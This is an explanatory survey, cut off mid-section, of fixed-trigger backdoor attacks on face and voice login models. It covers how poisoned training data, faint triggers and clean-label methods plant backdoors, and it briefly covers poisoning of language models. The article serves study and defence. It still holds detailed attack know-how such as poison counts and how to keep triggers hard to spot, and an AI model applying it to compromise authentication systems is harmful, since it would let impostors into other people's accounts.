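# Fixed-trigger backdoors in face and voice login: how poisoned training data lets an ordinary object or sound bypass authentication

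## How face and voice login works, and what a fixed-trigger backdoor is

Face and voice login systems use machine-learning models to decide whether the person at the camera or microphone is the account holder. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. In a login system, a backdoor can let a stranger in, and the trigger can be as ordinary as a pair of glasses, a sticker or a short sound.

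*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described an early case. A company replaces its staff badges with face recognition. An insider adds a few dozen photographs to the company's training data, showing various people in one particular pair of reading glasses, all labelled with the name of the same senior employee. The trained model recognises the staff as well as it ever did. But when a stranger later puts on those glasses and looks into the camera, the system identifies the stranger as the senior employee. A different pair does not have this effect. The glasses also work for other people and from several camera angles, though in Chen and colleagues' tests they worked better on some wearers than on others.

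### From recording to decision

*Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides voice login into three stages, which also describe face login. In the first stage, training, a developer feeds a neural network recordings of many people and adjusts it until recordings of the same person give similar outputs and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. The result is a feature extractor, a model that turns a face or voice recording into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the person.

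At enrolment, a new user supplies one or more recordings and the system stores the embedding. Zhai and colleagues' voice systems take several utterances and store the average of their embeddings, which reduces the effect of quirks in any single recording. At verification, the system computes a new embedding from the person at the sensor and compares it with the stored one. Neither step changes the extractor, so whatever it learned in training, including a backdoor, affects both.

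A face system usually runs several steps before the extractor, as Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of research review). A detector finds the face in the picture and marks points such as the eyes. An alignment step then turns and scales the face so that the eyes sit at standard positions. A liveness check, also called antispoofing, tests whether the sensor has a live person in front of it or only a photograph, screen or recording. The extractor comes last, and in their set-up it reduces a crop of 112 by 112 pixels to 512 numbers. The detector, liveness check and extractor are separate neural networks with separate training data, and each can carry a backdoor.

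The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. Most current systems use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. Some publications instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a small number means a match. The system accepts the user if the similarity reaches a threshold that the designer sets after training.

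### A worked example

This simplified example uses two numbers per embedding. Suppose Anna has enrolled and the system has stored (4, 3) for her, a vector of length 5. When she logs in, the camera picture yields (3, 4), also of length 5. The similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Suppose also that someone poisoned the training data to tie a pair of glasses to Anna's face. The table adds login attempts by three other people and another by Anna on a bad morning. All the figures are invented.

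| At the camera | Embedding | Similarity to Anna's record | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good light | (3, 4) | 0.96 | accepted | accepted |
| Anna, poor light | (12, −5) | 0.51 | accepted | rejected (false rejection) |
| Clara, who looks like Anna | (0, 5) | 0.60 | accepted (false acceptance) | rejected |
| Ben, who does not | (4, −3) | 0.28 | rejected | rejected |
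| Ben in the trigger glasses | (12, 5) | 0.97 | accepted (false acceptance) | accepted (false acceptance) |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system never turns Anna away, but it lets Clara in. At 0.70, it stops Clara but also stops Anna when the light is poor. No threshold always admits Anna and keeps Clara out, because Clara scores higher than Anna does in poor light. Designers describe this trade-off using the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostors let in, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine users turned away. Zhai and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized the sum of the two rates. Another common practice is to fix the false acceptance rate and tolerate whatever false rejection rate follows.

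When Ben wears the glasses, he scores higher than Anna, so a threshold high enough to keep him out would also lock her out.

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for a backdoored face model, in which two pictures match if the distance between them is below 0.25. Two photographs of the actor Rowan Atkinson are 0.12 apart, so they match. A photograph of Bruce Lee is 1.32 from Atkinson's. Adding a checkerboard pattern to Lee's picture reduces the distance to 0.19, so Lee passes as Atkinson. The altered picture is also 0.87 from Lee's own photograph, so the model no longer recognises him as Lee.

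On real systems, a stricter threshold rejects considerably more legitimate users. Le Roux and colleagues measured five unpoisoned face extractors on a public set of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. When they tightened the false acceptance rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the false rejection rate of the best extractor rose from 4.7 to 8.2 per cent, and that of the worst from 16.7 to 30.7 per cent. A cooperative user holding a phone at arm's length should do better. The US standards institute, NIST, made the same tenfold change to its required false match rate in a draft of its digital identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Testers normally measure such a rate with ordinary impostors who don't wear the trigger, so a system with a working backdoor can still score very well.

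### Fixed lists of people, and systems that enrol new ones

The badge system in the opening case recognizes only people on a fixed list. Its model gives each person on the list a probability and picks the person with the highest. This is called closed-set recognition. Chen and colleagues' test model chose among 1,283 people and gave a name only if the probability exceeded 0.85. In open-set recognition, the people who log in need not have appeared in the training data. The extractor is trained to tell faces or voices apart in general, and the system compares embeddings as described above. A bank that takes on new customers every day needs open-set recognition because it cannot retrain its model for each of them.

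This makes a large difference to the attacker. On a closed list, the attacker simply labels the poisoned photographs with the victim's name. In an open-set system the victim may have no name in the training data to which anyone could tie the glasses; the example with Anna quietly assumed that she had one. Researchers have tried two ways round this:

- In an all-to-one attack, the poisoned extractor sends every face with the trigger to the same small region of the embedding space. An accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and from then on anyone who wears it matches the accomplice's record.
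- In a universal or "master" attack, a single trigger matches many ordinary users who enrolled normally. This needs no accomplice and would be far more dangerous.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that attacks designed for closed-set tasks, where the list of people is fixed, work in simple classification but do poorly on open-set face recognition. Unnervik and colleagues had already complained that most published work on face backdoors treats the task as closed-set. A high success rate on a fixed list of people is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a bank's login.

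Systems also differ in how many stored records they search. In one-to-one login, the user claims an identity, for instance by opening an app under an account name, and the system compares the new embedding with that one record. In one-to-many identification, the user claims no identity, and the system searches all the records for a match, as a camera at an office door might. This gives an impostor many chances to match. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people on file, a stranger would match somebody about 9.5 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. An all-to-one attacker can use either kind of system, but in one-to-one login must also know which account the accomplice opened.

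### What counts as fixed, and what counts as physical

In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trigger static if it stays the same for every input and dynamic if it varies between inputs. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) used a narrower definition, in which a static trigger has both a fixed pattern and a fixed place in the image. A worn object such as glasses fits the first definition better than the second, because the pixels it produces change as the head turns or the lighting changes, even though the object itself stays the same.

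How much that matters depends on the training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained image classifiers to respond to a 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of small everyday pictures. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 50. Making the grey part of the square darker also weakened the attack sharply, but making it lighter did not. They made the attack more robust by randomly transforming the poisoned pictures before training, so that the trigger appeared in many positions and sizes. Face login should reduce part of the difficulty for glasses, though not for a sticker held in the hand, because alignment puts the eyes at standard positions and so places the glasses on nearly the same pixels each time.

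Static triggers also differ in how much of the input they cover. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) separates local triggers, such as a small patch in a corner, from global ones, which add a faint pattern to the whole image. Only local triggers are easy to wear. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds and noted that an attacker at a real camera may be unable to alter the entire image, though Unnervik and colleagues mention a projector as one way to do so.

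A physical trigger is one that a person can wear, hold or play in front of the sensor. A digital trigger requires someone to edit the image or sound file after the sensor captures it. Many experiments on "physical" triggers paste a picture of glasses onto photographs rather than putting real glasses in front of a camera. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that real objects can be highly effective triggers under many conditions, but that results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

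### Four attacks that resemble it

Spoofing is the most familiar way to cheat a biometric login. The attacker presents a copy of the victim, such as a printed photograph, a video replay, a mask or a voice recording. This requires material from the victim, and the liveness check exists to catch the copy. An attacker wearing a trigger presents their own live face, so a liveness check that works correctly will pass them. An attacker can also combine the two methods. If the backdoor is in the liveness model, the trigger can make that model accept a printed photograph as a live person.

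In a deepfake injection, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds synthetic video or audio into the data stream behind it. Industry tests for this separately from spoofing; iProov (2025), a face verification vendor, lists different certificates for the two. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the current revision of NIST's identity guidelines introduced requirements for detecting injection. Those controls look for forged media or a tampered stream. If the trigger is a pair of glasses on a real face, it reaches the system through the real camera, so there is no injection to detect. Adding a digital trigger at login, however, takes the same access to the stream as injecting a deepfake, and an attacker with that access may not need a backdoor.

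Adversarial patterns are the hardest to tell from backdoors, because they too can take the form of glasses or stickers. An adversarial attacker leaves the model untouched and computes a pattern that exploits errors the model already makes. Chen and colleagues contrasted earlier adversarial glasses, which had to be designed for each wearer, with their own trigger, a shop-bought pair that anyone could put on. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that adversarial attacks require heavy computation for each pair of attacker and victim, while backdoors require access to the training data.

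The number of people who can use a pattern does not reliably show whether it is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial pattern, though. Le Roux and colleagues describe a computed mask that gives all its wearers similar embeddings on a clean model, so an accomplice can enrol while wearing it and others who wear it can then match that enrolment. The mask works much like an all-to-one backdoor, but it is an adversarial pattern because nobody tampered with the training. NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. According to the OECD's description, its taxonomy lists evasion, the class that includes adversarial patterns, separately from poisoning.

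A conventional software backdoor is a piece of code, such as one that accepts a secret password for any account. Like a backdoor in a poisoned login system, it behaves normally until someone supplies the secret, and it is hard to notice from outside. A programmer who reads the source code can in principle find the offending lines, but in a poisoned login system every line of code may be exactly as its developers wrote it. Training has stored the association between the glasses and the victim in the model's numerical parameters, which no one can read the way a programmer reads code. Unnervik and colleagues point out that it is difficult to verify that nobody has tampered with a model.

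### What the attacker needs

The attacker must at least be able to influence some of the training data and later have someone present the trigger at the sensor. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the model's design, cannot see the rest of the training data and can add only a small number of examples. Adding or altering training examples to create a backdoor is called data poisoning, and the poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. The glasses attack by Chen and colleagues used roughly 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of 600,000, a poison rate below 0.01 per cent.

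In a poison-label attack, the poisoned examples have false labels, such as one employee's name on photographs of various people. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds only the trigger and keeps every label correct, so a reviewer who checks names against faces finds nothing wrong.

Other studies assume a more powerful attacker. Zhai and colleagues let the attacker freely edit the whole training set, but not know who will enrol. Unnervik and colleagues also let the attacker interfere with the training procedure and with ready-made models that the victim downloads. In the all-to-one attack, the attacker also has an accomplice who can enrol. Each situation is plausible for some organisation, but success under these assumptions does not show that an outsider who can only contribute a few pictures would succeed.

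### Three measures of a result

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the system treats as the attacker intends. Li and colleagues exclude inputs that truly belong to the target, since the system should accept those anyway. Studies also differ in what they count as a success. For all-to-one attacks, Le Roux and colleagues count pairs of different people, both with the trigger, whom the system identifies as the same person. Zhai and colleagues play a series of trigger sounds and record a success if any of them passes. By this measure, attacks succeeded up to 4 per cent of the time against their unpoisoned models, which is the baseline for the 45 to 64 per cent they report against poisoned ones.

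Unnervik and colleagues trained many copies of a face model with a small trigger and obtained a mean success rate of 39 per cent, with a spread of 43 points either way. The copies did not learn the backdoor consistently, so the mean is a poor guide to any one of them.

The second measure is accuracy on normal users. A high attack success rate means little without it, because a model that accepts everybody also accepts everyone with a trigger. Zhai and colleagues came close to this when they applied one trigger sound to all the speakers in a training set. On one model the attack succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, but the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates rose from 12.0 to 21.1 per cent, and an operator would have noticed that the system was broken. In Chen and colleagues' pasted-glasses tests, by comparison, the poisoned models scored between 97.5 and 98.0 per cent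 on normal photographs, against 97.83 per cent for the clean model. For open-set systems, the equivalent check is whether the false rejection rate has changed at the same false acceptance rate.

The third measure is the success rate with a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, sticker or sound. If any sunglasses let an attacker log in, the model may just be bad at recognising faces with covered eyes, which is a fault but not a backdoor that only the attacker can use. People would also notice a backdoor that worked with any glasses once ordinary users wearing them began to log in under someone else's name. Chen and colleagues tried several wrong pairs of glasses and found a success rate of 0 per cent, even when they dropped the requirement that the model be at least 85 per cent confident.

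## Why a few poisoned examples are enough: the mathematics of the attack

An insider who adds 50 photographs to a training set of 600,000 contributes one picture in 12,000. That can be enough to plant a backdoor because training adjusts the model to fit every example it can, even rare ones, and a picture with a trigger is unusually easy to fit.

### The training objective

Training changes a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. For a model that picks a name from a list, the usual loss on one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the labelled person. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

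Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the total loss on a poisoned training set as two sums:

total loss(θ) = Σ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ loss(θ, x′ⱼ, t)

The first sum covers the clean photographs xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second covers the poisoned photographs x′ⱼ, which all contain the trigger and carry the target label t. The developer does not know that some of the photographs are poisoned. Ordinary training minimises both sums together, so the attacker does not need to change the training code.

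The two sums hardly conflict. Clean photographs do not contain the trigger, so the model can learn almost any response to it without raising the first sum. Recognising ordinary faces less well would raise the first sum without lowering the second. The model with the lowest total therefore recognises ordinary faces and also responds to the trigger as the attacker intends. Wenger and colleagues found that the clean loss of their backdoored face models closely followed that of unpoisoned models. The exception was a pair of clip-on earrings, which sit at the edge of the face, where the models respond weakly. With that trigger, normal accuracy also fell.

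The loss also gives more influence to examples that the model gets wrong. Each photograph raises the score of its labelled name in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that name. This value is 0.01 for a clean photograph with p at 0.99 and 0.99 for a poisoned one with p at 0.01, so the poisoned photograph has as much influence as 99 clean ones that the model already recognises. Because the poisoned photographs show many different faces, only the glasses can explain their shared label.

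The backdoor works for people who wear the trigger but weren't in the training data for the same reason that any trained model works on new pictures. Chen and colleagues point out that a large model can fit its training data closely, and that what it learns carries over to test pictures produced in the same way.

### Writing the trigger into a picture

Most experiments insert the trigger by editing the training photographs. Le Roux and colleagues use a formula that, slightly rearranged, gives each pixel of the poisoned picture as:

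x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × [α × T + (1 − α) × x]

Here x is the original pixel and T is the trigger's pixel. The mask M is 1 where the trigger is and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Chen and colleagues earlier defined three kinds of trigger that all fit this formula. The table applies the formula to a skin pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 40.

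| Trigger | Where M is 1 | α | Resulting pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern blended over the whole picture | everywhere | 0.2 | 168 |
| Solid glasses, as if worn | on the glasses | 1 | 40 |
| Faint glasses, for training pictures only | on the glasses | 0.2 | 168 |

The faint glasses are hard for a reviewer to spot in the training data, and the attacker can still wear a solid pair at login. Le Roux and colleagues' own triggers include a solid 15-by-15-pixel patch, which covers 1.8 per cent of a 112-by-112 face crop, and a wave pattern that covers the whole face at an opacity of 0.3.

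### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a face

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor as a shortcut designed by the attacker. A shortcut is a feature that lets a model predict the label without learning the harder task it was meant to learn. To recognise Anna, a model has to combine many small cues, such as the spacing of her eyes and the line of her jaw, which all look different when she turns her head or the light changes. Her photographs therefore push the model's parameters in directions that only partly agree. The trigger, however, appears as nearly the same pixels with the same label every time.

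Photographs change a model's parameter more when they all push it in the same direction. Suppose each of 50 photographs moves one parameter a single step up or down. If all 50 agree, the parameter moves 50 steps. If the directions are random, most of the steps cancel and it typically ends up about 7 steps from where it began (the square root of 50). The steps agree almost completely for a pasted trigger, but only partly for facial cues.

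Measurements of the loss during training mostly support this. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested. For six of them, the poisoned-example loss was almost zero after two passes through the training data. This loss also fell faster at higher poison rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, but with a simple patch trigger the loss was no lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones, even though the backdoor worked very well on test pictures.

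Both of those studies concern image classifiers in general. For face extractors, Le Roux and colleagues report that faces with the trigger typically began to match one another earlier in training than ordinary photographs of the same person did, and their defence exploits this difference. They suggest that coarse triggers such as a patch are easier to learn than fine facial detail. But their patch consists of random pixels, which contain plenty of fine detail, so a better explanation may be that the patch never changes.

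It does not follow that an attacker should make the trigger as strong as possible in training. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that beyond a certain point, a stronger training trigger weakens the attack. Suppose a model needs a total push of 10 to give a poisoned picture the target label. If the training trigger has strength 5, the model must learn a weight of 2 for it. If it has strength 50, a weight of 0.2 is enough. An attacker who can only show a trigger of strength 5 at login then gets a push of 10 from the first model and just 1 from the second. In their simplest case, the weight that the model learns for a trigger of strength s is approximately

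weight = A × s / (B + C × s²)

where A, B and C depend on the data, the poison rate and the training settings. The weight rises to a peak at s = √(B/C) and then falls.

The proof assumes a linear model, two classes whose points each follow a bell-shaped distribution, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a deep network that they trained to separate two classes of small everyday pictures, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Nobody has shown where the peak lies for glasses on a face, but the result suggests that faint glasses in the training pictures need not weaken the attack.

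### A name in a classifier, a region in an extractor

When the model chooses from a fixed list of people, it learns something close to a rule that anyone wearing these glasses should be given one particular name. Its last layer has a set of weights for each name, and training on the poisoned pictures strengthens the connection between the glasses and that name.

A feature extractor does not output names, but its developer normally trains it on photographs labelled by person. Typical large-margin losses, such as those Le Roux and colleagues used, give each person in the training set a reference direction in the embedding space. They penalise the model unless each photograph lies closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's, by a set margin. If the poisoned photographs all carry one person's label, training moves their embeddings towards that person's direction. The developer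 later discards the reference directions, but the extractor still maps faces with the trigger to that part of the space, where Le Roux and colleagues say the backdoor "reserves a region".

The all-to-one attack needs an accomplice because a customer who enrolled without the trigger has an embedding somewhere else. A master attack is also difficult. If the embeddings of different people were spread evenly through 512 dimensions, the similarity between a fixed trigger embedding and a stranger's record would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, far too low for a match. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so an attacker can aim for a crowded part of the space, but one point still cannot be close to everybody. In one version of the attack, Le Roux and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance between poisoned and clean embeddings. If the clean embeddings stay fixed, the penalty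 is smallest when the poisoned embeddings are at the average of the clean ones, which need not be close to any particular person. Training can also reduce the penalty by moving the clean embeddings closer together, but this makes the model worse at telling people apart. In line with this, their most successful master attacks came from the models that had learned their normal task least well.

### False labels and correct labels

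The argument so far assumes a poison-label attack, where the false label forces the model to use the trigger. In a clean-label attack on a face model, the trigger appears only on genuine photographs of the target.

In its simple form this works badly, because the model can recognise the target from the face alone. p soon approaches 1, and by the 1 − p rule the poisoned pictures then almost stop changing the model. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried it on an image classifier with ten possible target classes. Even with 25 per cent poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. They then altered the pictures slightly, so that a person would still agree with the label but the content would be hard for a model to classify. The model now had to rely on the trigger, and the attack worked.

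*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three ways around the problem. One is this suppression of the normal features, and another is to design an especially strong trigger pattern. The third is feature collision, in which the attacker crafts correctly labelled pictures whose internal representation in the model matches that of a chosen target.

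Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that change the labels. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two well-known clean-label attacks succeeded only 48 and 2 per cent of the time when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the experimenters raised the share to half. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label attack that outperforms earlier ones. Its trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker can compute from a formula without training a model or seeing the data. The design is based on the idea that a trigger must shift the model's internal features distinctively and consistently enough for the model to learn it alongside the normal content.

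Le Roux and colleagues give poison rates of 0.05 for their poison-label attacks and 0.3 for their clean-label ones. The second figure is presumably a share of the target's own pictures, because one person's photographs cannot make up 30 per cent of a training set with thousands of people in it. If so, a clean-label attack could involve far fewer photographs in total than a poison-label attack, despite its higher rate.

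### Count, share and the size of a batch

A developer does not show the model all the training data at once. Training proceeds in batches, and the parameters change a little after each one. Le Roux and colleagues used batches of 1,024 face pictures. The average number of poisoned pictures in a batch is the batch size times the poison rate:

| Poison rate | Average per batch | Batches with none | Average gap between batches with at least one |
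|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.51 | 60% | 2.5 batches |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 90% | 10 batches |

Their extractor learned the backdoor at the higher of these rates but not at the lower. They suggest that when poisoned pictures are too rare, the model forgets the trigger between appearances.

A simplified model shows how forgetting could produce such a sharp change. Let w be the strength of the backdoor. Each poisoned picture adds an amount g to it, and each batch of training on other pictures wears away a fraction d. If a batch contains r poisoned pictures on average, w settles at about

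w = g × r / d

If g is 1, d is 0.01 and the trigger works once w reaches 20, the attack succeeds with r at 0.5, because w climbs towards 50. With r at 0.1, the attack fails however long training lasts, because w levels off at 10. If d is zero, the model forgets nothing and w grows with the number of poisoned pictures seen, so even with r at 0.1 it reaches 20 after 200 batches. On this account, how quickly the model forgets determines whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pictures or on their number.

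Le Roux and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the number of poisoned pictures. On a training set of fixed size, cutting the rate to a fifth also cuts the number to a fifth, so either change could have caused the failure.

Results from models that summarise computer code also cast doubt on the idea that the gap between poisoned batches is what matters. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that, with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when each batch held one example and less than 5 per cent when it held 32. With one example per batch, 999 updates in 1,000 contain no poison, yet the backdoor took hold best in this setting. This is probably because each poisoned example then gets its own update, with no clean examples to dilute it. Smaller batches also mean more updates in total. If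 face extractors behave the same way, the figure of 0.5 poisoned pictures per batch describes one training set-up and is not a general safety limit.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. One hundred documents were too few. Further training on clean text only slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made the model switch language, so d in the simplified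 model was small.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a language model that operates software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data, and successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

There is also a theoretical argument that the share of poisoned examples matters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, the best possible defence on a training set of N examples can tolerate up to roughly N/n poisoned examples. If so, a larger clean training set gives more protection. But the conjecture covers all kinds of poisoning and assumes an ideal defence, and a developer who simply trains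 on everything gets no such benefit.

This question is still open for face models. Chen and colleagues used a single training set, and under their procedure the poisoned share depends on how many genuine photographs the target has. To balance the data, they drew 90 pictures of each person for every training pass. If the target has 100 genuine photographs and the attacker adds 50, about 30 of the 90 draws will be poisoned. If the target has 1,000, only about 4 will be. The model can therefore see the same 50 pictures about seven times as often, depending on whom the attacker impersonates.

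### When a backdoor is learnable at all

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a backdoor is possible only if the model has spare capacity, meaning that it can get every normal input right and still give arbitrary answers to some inputs that never normally occur. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every normal photograph, a linear model can give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on those photographs. An attacker can then use that weight to change the model's answer by lighting up the pixel. More generally, if inputs have d dimensions but normal data occupy only s of them, at least d − s independent backdoors are available. If normal data fill the whole space, some simple linear models cannot be backdoored.

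In their result, too, the number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data. It depends on the complexity of the model and the reliability the attacker wants. The result assumes two labels in rough balance, a model that can fit the true labels perfectly, and a learner that minimises its errors on the training set. The number it gives may be enormous for a large neural network, so the result explains why a small share of poisoned examples can be enough, but does not predict that 50 photographs will be enough.

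In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed attacks that add the same trigger to every poisoned input. They found that success depends on the poison rate, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. The best direction is the one in which clean examples become rare most quickly. If clean examples do not vary at all in some direction, a tiny trigger in that direction is enough. The analysis assumes two labels and clean data that thin out steadily away from the centre of each class. Flynn and colleagues similarly found that, for their linear models, the best trigger lies in the direction in which normal data vary least.

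*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor with high probability, even if the attacker has not seen the training data. The attacker must know, among other things, the size of the training set, the learning method and a limit R on how large an input can be. For a linear classifier, the proof requires the size of the poisoned example to exceed n × τ × R, where n is the number of training examples and τ limits how far the trigger's direction overlaps with the direction of any clean example. With 600,000 photographs and a τ of 0.03, that is 18,000 times the largest permitted input, which is brighter than any photograph can be. Peinemann and colleagues succeeded with much smaller values on standard datasets, but they did not study whether anyone would notice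 the odd example.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats, kept the correct labels, and trained a model that tended to classify any picture containing a hat as a cat. Since some cats might really wear hats, nothing in the data marks these pictures as an attack. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to the training set. Their method for finding backdoors assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, because backdoors can't be identified without some assumption of this kind.

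Ordinary training can create similar weaknesses without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns in clean models that act much like planted triggers. A face model might learn to link an unusual pair of glasses to one person if that person always wore them in the training data.

### What the theory cannot settle

None of these theorems covers a complete face or voice login. Most deal with two labels, while an open-set extractor has to distinguish people who were not in its training data. The theorems of Wang, Flynn and Peinemann also treat the trigger as a fixed list of numbers added to every input. Real glasses cover part of the face, reflect the room and change shape in the picture as the head turns, and the camera then adjusts the exposure and compresses the image. The attacker therefore has much less control over the trigger's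 strength at login than in the training data.

How well a backdoor works with a physical trigger has to be measured by experiment. Le Roux and colleagues trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note, and the backdoor worked every time on edited pictures. With a real note in front of a camera, about 70 per cent of attempts passed the complete system when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20 per cent when they were taken on different days.

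## Laboratory tests on fixed lists of people: edited photographs and worn objects

The first evidence that an ordinary object can act as a trigger for face recognition comes from two studies. In 2017, Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto photographs and then tested real glasses on five friends. Wenger and colleagues later photographed ten volunteers wearing seven different objects. Both teams tested models that choose a name from a fixed list. Later researchers confirmed that worn objects work well as triggers. They also found that photographs with pasted-on objects can be a poor substitute for real ones in the training data, and that an attack can work without false labels.

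### Glasses pasted onto photographs

Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch on 600,000 still frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. They used small versions of the frames, 47 by 55 pixels each. The clean model's accuracy of 97.83 per cent probably overstates how well it recognises faces. The video collection has only about two clips per person, so many test frames must have looked very similar to training frames.

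Their first attack used no accessory. They took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them with someone else's name. In all ten repetitions, the model assigned the false name to the original photograph and to each of 20 new noisy copies. But these test pictures differed from the poisoned ones only in their noise, and a camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice. Five examples are enough for a model to memorise a picture, but the experiment did not test whether they would let the person in the picture through a live login.

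The glasses attack is harder because the trigger has to work on many faces. Chen and colleagues pasted purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto photographs of different people. With 57 poisoned photographs and medium-sized glasses, the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

The thin black frames did much worse when Chen and colleagues made the glasses in the training photographs faint, at 20 per cent opacity. With 57 poisoned photographs, the success rate was above 90 per cent for purple sunglasses but 7 per cent for large black frames. For medium black frames, 115 photographs gave 22 per cent. With 577 photographs, the success rate was above 90 per cent for all the glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

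They also blended patterns over the whole face, which partly tests the theorem by Flynn and colleagues that too strong a training trigger weakens the attack. When the test pattern was random noise at 10 per cent opacity, training at 10 per cent opacity beat training at 20 per cent for every number of poisoned photographs. When the test pattern was at 50 per cent opacity, the order reversed. With 115 poisoned photographs, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time after training at 10 per cent opacity and 97 per cent after training at 20 per cent. In Flynn's linear model, the same training strength would be best for every test. The deep network seems to have learned something about how strong the pattern should look, so an attacker who will wear a solid object has less reason to train with a very faint version of it.

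### When the early layers are clean

Many developers download a face model that somebody else has trained and adapt it. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. They left those layers unchanged and trained only the last one, which turns the network's internal description of a face into one of the 1,283 names.

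| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solid purple sunglasses, medium | 57 photographs: about 90% | 115 photographs: 86%; 230: 93% |
| Faint purple sunglasses in training, medium | 57 photographs: over 90% | 577 photographs: 85%; 1,154: 95% |
| Random noise over the whole face | 115 photographs: 97% | 11 photographs: nearly 100% |

The clean layers made the sunglasses attacks harder and the noise attack easier. The last layer can only use differences that the earlier layers pass on. Faint sunglasses probably change the internal description very little, because a good face model has learned to ignore such small changes. A face under random noise looks unlike anything in the celebrity photographs, so its description is presumably far from that of any normal face and easy to associate with a name. A trusted base model therefore makes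 some triggers harder to implant, but a developer who adapts it with poisoned photographs can still end up with a backdoor.

### Real glasses on five people

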